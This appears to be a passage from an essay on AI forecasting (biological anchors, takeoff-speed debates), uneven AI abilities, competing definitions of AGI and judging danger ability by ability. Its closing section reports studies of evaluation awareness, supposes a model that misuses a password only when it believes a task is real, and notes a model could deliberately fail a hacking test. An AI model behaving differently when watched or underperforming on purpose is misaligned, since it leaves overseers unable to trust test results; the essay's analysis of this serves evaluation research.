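The other 10% was for the possibility that even the evolution estimate was too low. For that estimate, Cotra assumed that our typical ancestor was a tiny creature like a nematode worm, whose nervous system does about 10⁴ FLOP a second, and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Together they would have done 10²⁵ FLOP a second. The first neurons appeared roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago, so the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

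By this count, Grok 4's training run was equal to about 50 seconds of evolution. No animal could do anything Grok 4 can do after 50 seconds of evolution, so evolution must have been a very inefficient way to produce those abilities. Cotra points out that natural populations are far larger than an efficient search would need, and that luck has a large effect on which animals survive. On the other hand, the total covers only brains, and rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating enough of the world for the animals to live in.

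Cotra combined these figures with forecasts of spending, computer prices and algorithms to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She put the chance at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the 1990s, thought the whole approach was wrong. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers and brains use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He argues that they also use computation differently, so the amount of computation in a brain, or in evolution, is almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive.

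He also thought the evolution estimate was bound to be too high. It is the amount of computation needed to produce a mind without understanding anything about how minds work. Researchers keep learning, so he expected them to find a more efficient method long before they had enough computing power to repeat evolution.

The objection is very strong against Moravec, who treated the brain's speed as the point at which AI would arrive. It is weaker against Cotra, who used measurements of real neural networks as well as biology and included a forecast of better algorithms. Her evolution estimate is still useful as a rough ceiling. If 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough without any new ideas, the true requirement is probably lower. Yudkowsky wanted to discard the number, but his second point supports using it as a ceiling.

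Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and concluded that its date was about 20 years too late. He blames the technology forecasts much more than the biology. Cotra had expected effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. According to later figures, the factor was 10.7, which over five years produces a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. When John Crox put the later figures into a related model from 2023, its estimate for human-level AI moved to 2030.

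This doesn't show that the biological estimates were right, because many different guesses about the brain would give similar dates if growth continued at 10.7 times a year. At that rate, an estimate that is ten times too high delays the forecast by only about a year. Yudkowsky had expected some new approach to make such calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks that hadn't happened by February 2026, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before the 2050s.

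Cotra has also moved her forecasts earlier. In 2022 she put her median for transformative AI at about 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to bring it about. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that by the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every job done remotely on a computer.

### Chimpanzees and people

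People also draw on biology when they argue about whether AI will improve steadily or in sudden leaps. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated recently by evolutionary standards. A human brain is about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's and has a little over twice as many cortical neurons, and Herculano-Houzel describes it as a scaled-up primate brain. Chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites, but humans have built cities and gone to the Moon.

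Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that small changes in design can have enormous effects. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that evolution did not need vastly more time or vastly larger brains to get from an ape to a human. AI might improve just as sharply. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people with this kind of view expect developers to "crack the code" at some unpredictable point, after which AI would quickly leave humans as far behind as humans have left mice.

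Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing in forests, not for producing technology, and that humans are not so overwhelmingly better at surviving and reproducing. Once selection began to favour abilities that help with technology, those abilities improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expected them to take the easy gains as they find them.

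A horse breeder might select for speed for a hundred generations and ignore jumping. If she then started selecting for jumping, it would probably improve a lot in the first few generations, because the easy improvements had not yet been made. If she had selected for both from the start, there would have been no such spurt after the hundredth generation.

Christiano's reply depends on developers knowing what to select for. They can easily check whether code runs, but it is much harder to check whether a model has good judgment about which research to pursue. Developers could neglect an ability like that for years, and it could then improve suddenly when someone found a way to train it. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt sudden gains in abilities that developers can measure than in those they can't.

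### Apes and toddlers

Yudkowsky's reading also assumes that most of the gap comes from individual brains, but much of it may come from culture. No one person could work out from scratch how to hunt seals in the Arctic or build a Moon rocket. People can do both because each generation starts with what earlier ones learned.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this idea in 2007. They gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a tool. The others were social, such as copying a solution, following a gaze or understanding a pointing finger.

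On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans did somewhat worse. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right and the apes only about 35%. The researchers concluded that young children have a particular advantage over apes in learning from other people, rather than greater intelligence in every way. This advantage later gives them access to the rest of their culture's knowledge.

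The social comparison was somewhat unfair to the apes, because the experimenters were human and only the children were learning from their own species. This could have widened the social gap, but it doesn't explain why the chimpanzees did as well as the children on the physical tests. Children also improve a great deal after two and a half, so the results don't show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well about objects.

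If culture explains much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans, then the gap is weaker evidence that a small change can make one mind vastly more intelligent. It may still be evidence that a small change can have vast consequences, if the change lets each generation build on the last. But those consequences took a long time to appear. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago.

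Language models get much of this cultural inheritance at the start, because they learn from text that people wrote, and they can't get the same benefit again. However, AI systems might be better than people at sharing what they learn, since a developer can copy an improved model any number of times, while each child has to learn to read from scratch. The role of culture therefore weakens Yudkowsky's evidence but doesn't rule out his conclusion.

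### What the record of AI progress can decide

Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that AI progress has been mostly smooth, with two accelerations. The amount of computation in the largest training runs began to grow faster around 2010. Time horizons began to lengthen faster around 2024, when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. The second change slightly resembles the one Yudkowsky had in mind, because a new method brought faster gains, but progress sped up without a sudden leap.

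The faster trend in time horizons was continuing in April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Epoch's Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, also rose steadily, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the trend of 14 or 15 that Epoch has reported since 2024.

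A single benchmark can give a very different impression of the same period. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.5% in March 2026, 30% in July and 62.7% in September. Steady improvement in the underlying ability could produce such a jump, because on the kind of success curve that Zhou and colleagues fitted, only a few levels of ability separate almost certain failure from almost certain success. The gap between chimpanzees and people may look abrupt partly for the same reason, if technology requires a level of ability that only our ancestors reached.

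The measurements are also getting too imprecise to detect a leap. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, notes that the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that the true gain could have been anywhere from almost nothing to more than tenfold.

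Weeks earlier, Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her prediction to more than 100 hours. She also described how steady progress could accelerate. People usually divide months-long projects into smaller jobs, so a system that could reliably do 80 hours of work might manage much longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself. She doubts this would work completely, because whoever does each piece usually needs some understanding of the whole.

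Yudkowsky and Christiano have tested their views against each other at least once. In early 2022, Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. That result alone favours Yudkowsky's view by about two to one, but the question was mainly about how fast AI would improve, and progress can be both fast and steady.

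The smooth record is weak evidence for Christiano's view, because Yudkowsky's view allows for years of ordinary progress before a leap. If, to use invented numbers, a record this smooth had a 90% chance of occurring under Christiano's view and a 60% chance under Yudkowsky's, it would multiply the odds in favour of Christiano's view by only 1.5.

Christiano proposed a clearer test in 2018. If he is right, world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. World growth is still around 3%, so neither doubling has happened, and the test does not yet support either side.

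## What human level means when abilities are uneven

People who forecast when AI will reach human level assume that we could tell when it had. This would be easy if a system's abilities all rose together, but AI systems tend to be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Researchers often call this jagged intelligence.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a word problem about how many kiwis Oliver has. He picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that irrelevant details like this made every model they tested do substantially worse. Some children would probably subtract the five as well, but few mathematical olympiad medalists would, and by 2025 some AI systems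 could win medals at that level.

### What an average hides

Suppose two systems take four tests, each marked out of 10. The scores are invented.

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 9 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 9 | 7 |
| Reading diagrams | 9 | 5 |
| Remembering last week's work | 1 | 8 |
| Average | 7 | 7 |

If people also average 7, both systems are at human level by this measure. But someone with a list of separate maths problems should choose System A, while someone who wants an assistant for a six-month project should probably choose System B, because they would have to explain the project to System A again every week.

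A different kind of average can give more weight to weak abilities. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which gives System A about 5.2 and System B about 6.9. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) calculates scores with a range of averages that differ greatly in how much they let strengths make up for weaknesses. Giving weak abilities more weight is fairer to System B, but the score still doesn't show that System A's problem is memory.

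### Questions that are easy for people

Uneven abilities would cause less trouble if a system made its mistakes where people expected them. Users could then trust it with easy questions and check its answers to hard ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this was possible with 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The questions covered sums, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as shortening a schedule. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to get it wrong.

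The models failed more often on harder questions, but most also failed on some of the easiest. A model might add two 50-digit numbers correctly and then get 3913 + 92 wrong. Newer models had improved mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. They also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked sensible. People asked to check the answers often accepted wrong ones. Users could rely on both the models and their own checking only for easy sums and many of the anagrams.

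These models date from 2020 to 2023, and the study excluded models that reason at length or use tools. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar mistakes by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, but hand-picked examples can't show how common the mistakes were.

Korea's college entrance exam measures human difficulty better, because hundreds of thousands of students take it each year. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 of the exam's maths questions for which student error rates were available. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a late 2025 model, got 99.4% right when it reasoned at length, so it failed at most two questions that students find easy.

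Weaker models still made odd mistakes. Among 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students got wrong, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B failed 11 that the immediate-answer version got right. Park and colleagues also report that, of two models with similar scores, one can fail on questions people find hard and the other on questions people find easy. Their measure doesn't establish this, because it compares how much reasoning reduces failures on hard and easy questions, not how many failures remain on each. If reasoning cut a model's failures from 100% to 10% on hard questions and from 100% to 20% on easy ones, the measure would be 90 − 80, or +10. In the researchers' illustration, a positive value means that a model fails where people fail, but this model would fail more often on the easy questions after reasoning.

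Two other studies seem to conflict on whether reasoning makes a model's difficulties more like ours. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small models on deliberately confusing computer code. The reasoning models tended to fail on the same tasks as people, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, while the others showed almost no such tendency. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity before it answered maths competition problems to predict which ones would be hard for it. The correlation between these predictions and how hard students found the problems fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as the model reasoned for longer.

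The Korean results suggest how both could be right. With reasoning, very weak models went from failing almost everywhere to failing mainly where students did. The strongest models hardly failed anywhere with reasoning, and so few mistakes can't follow the human pattern closely. How hard people find a question may therefore predict a mediocre model's mistakes better than an excellent model's.

In July 2026, AI models still did far worse than people on some visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents 85 questions that require looking at an image repeatedly, such as following a tangled rope from one end to the other and listing the labels along it. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Agents that could write and run their own code to examine the images scored between 24.7% and 50.6%.

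Three people are a small sample, but the lowest score among them was 94.1%, so chance can't explain the gap. Using an image generator to make the pictures look like photographs could have changed some of the right answers, but then people would have done badly too. Narayanan's objection to Moravec's paradox does apply, because Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that they expected to expose a particular weakness. Their results therefore show that large gaps exist but not how common they are. The Korean examiners didn't choose their questions to expose a weakness, and the best models scored almost perfectly on them. Zhang and colleagues' results also predate GPT-6 Astra.

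Test designers can easily assume that a question is simple for people without checking. *BrainBench* (2026) contains 100 common-sense questions meant to be trivially easy for people, but it did not test them on a human group. On three of the questions, all eight Claude and GPT models it tested were wrong every time.

### Three ways to define AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides the mind into ten areas using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used description of human abilities based on a century of test results. Each area is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

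GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 3 for speed and 4 for vision. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so a geometric mean would give both zero overall, even though GPT-5's total is more than double GPT-4's. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile, because a system could score 90 and still be unable to store new long-term memories.

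They also warn that strengths can hide weaknesses. For example, a developer can put a lot of background into a long context window to make up for a model's lack of lasting memory. They expect this workaround to fail on work that takes days or weeks. But people also rely on notes, and if notes let a system finish a long project, whoever uses it has little reason to object.

The scheme also shares the bar exam's basic problem, because psychologists wrote its tests for people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a standardised procedure doesn't solve this. Mitchell adds that the designers of IQ tests could assume that no test-taker had memorised large parts of the internet.

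Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, grades AI systems by level instead of setting a single pass mark. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th, and a Virtuoso system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The paper rates generality separately, and it classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman at a narrow task and ChatGPT as general but only Emerging.

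To be a Competent AGI, a system must reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks. This allows for uneven abilities, but it makes the result depend on how someone counts tasks. A model that fails at nearly all visual tasks could still qualify if the list contains few of them.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models already have it. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. No individual can do all of these tasks, so they think it unfair to demand perfection from a machine. We also judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.

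Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of evidence, according to Johnson's article for the University of California. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, the second includes olympiad medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues consider the first two tiers enough and say that the best models have reached both.

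The amnesia that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about might not count against this view. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, David Duffy compares language models to people with neurological conditions that affect memory or vision, who can still be generally intelligent. This is a good reply to the claim that one severe weakness rules out general intelligence. It also shows how demanding the 100-point scheme is, since many intelligent people would fail it.

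The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a different objection, that an enormous table of stored answers could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent. When we judge people by their answers, we also know that a human brain produced them, and Maudlin thinks we are right to use that knowledge. The table example shows that behaviour can't guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't show that any particular model works like the table.

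The same model can therefore meet one of the three definitions but not another, even if everyone agrees about what it can do. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms meant the same thing. The change matters because many people associate AGI with mass automation or danger, and neither follows from passing the first two tiers.

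### Does general intelligence need a body?

Chen and colleagues say that requiring a body is an anthropocentric bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only from radio messages. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it.

Daniel Story, replying on Daily Nous, finds it inconsistent that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do and then call it biased to include the human tasks that involve movement. Will Conner objects that people who think a body is necessary don't usually mean a human one, and many of them would call some molluscs intelligent. They think a body is necessary because general intelligence may require responding to feedback from an environment. He adds that Hawking did have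 a body, and that an alien could be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

Story's objection is hard to answer without changing the definition. Morris and colleagues avoid it by explicitly limiting their levels to non-physical tasks. Conner's point about feedback is a serious reason to doubt a system that only answers questions. But it supports a need for interaction more than a need for a body, since a coding agent gets feedback when its program crashes.

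Asking for physical skill is not anthropocentric when the work requires it. *The 2026 AI Index* reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). That figure is important to someone planning for the future of home care, but much less so to someone worried about computer crime.

### Judging danger one ability at a time

A model that breaks into a hospital's network does the same damage whether or not it can trace a rope in a photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish AGI from AI that could create a pandemic or run cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure. They note that such strategically important systems could arrive before or after AGI.

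On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework (*Path to Astra*). Under the framework's April 2025 version, a model could reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Two days later, ARC Prize published Astra's record scores on its games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

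The two statements are compatible. ARC Prize declined to make a claim about general intelligence but did not find that Astra lacks it, and OpenAI's designation covered only one field. A law that required safeguards only after everyone agreed a model was AGI would not apply to Astra, despite what OpenAI believes the model can do to computer networks.

Evaluators also need to work out which abilities a particular harm requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has four steps and a model can do three of them 90% of the time but the fourth only 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model completes the attack about 7% of the time (0.9³ × 0.1). But if a criminal can do the fourth step reliably, the two together succeed about 73% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to test the model working with a capable person as well as alone. Similarly, a model with poor physical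 skills could still help someone make biological weapons if it can guide a person who has a laboratory.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these judgments depend on tests, and a model may detect that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The clues might be an unrealistic company name, an overly convenient opportunity to misbehave, or a problem that resembles a published benchmark.

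In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They showed models a mixture of both and asked how likely each example was to be a test. Given one test and one real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The researchers asked directly, so this doesn't show that a model would consider the question unprompted or behave differently as a result.

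There is some evidence that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with this recognition. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. Suppressing part of a network can have other effects, so this does not prove that the model had been behaving well because it knew it was being tested.

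If a model behaves better when it believes it is being tested, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in real use, just as speeds recorded by a speed camera are a poor guide to the rest of the road because drivers often slow down near it. Suppose a model misuses a password in 10% of the tasks it believes are real, but never in tasks it believes are tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misuse the password in 1% of trials but in 10% of users' tasks, provided it believes those tasks are real. Running more trials would only measure the 1% more precisely. As with Clever Hans, evaluators have to change the conditions, either by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work or by checking a sample of real use.

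Evaluation awareness weakens some results more than others. A model can deliberately fail a hacking test, but it can't break into a well-secured system without the ability to do so. A high score on a dangerous ability is therefore still good evidence that the model has it, as long as the test is sound. A low score is less reassuring if the model may have recognised the test and had some reason to fail. Good behaviour is the easiest result to fake, because the model only has to behave well during the test.

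### Keeping the phrase

The term "human level" is worth keeping even though it has no exact boundary. Chen and colleagues point out that we can recognise clear cases without one. A person clearly has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't. The public also needs some way to discuss a change that could affect most jobs, and few people will read an 18-part ability profile. "Adult" is just as rough a term. We let people vote at 18 without measuring their maturity, but we require them to pass a driving test before they drive.

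Other definitions of AGI can be worse. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies can also make billions, as the iPhone has. A profit figure is easier to check in a contract, but it is very weak evidence of what a system can do.

But the phrase is too rough to track progress. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* made its claim in 2023 about models far weaker than today's. If that claim was right, "AGI" describes both those models and the models of 2026, so the label can't show what has changed since.

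Claims of human level are more useful when they name the task, the people and the conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3, because it used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Other researchers can check a claim like that and ask which interface Astra used, since it scored much lower on the Standard harness.
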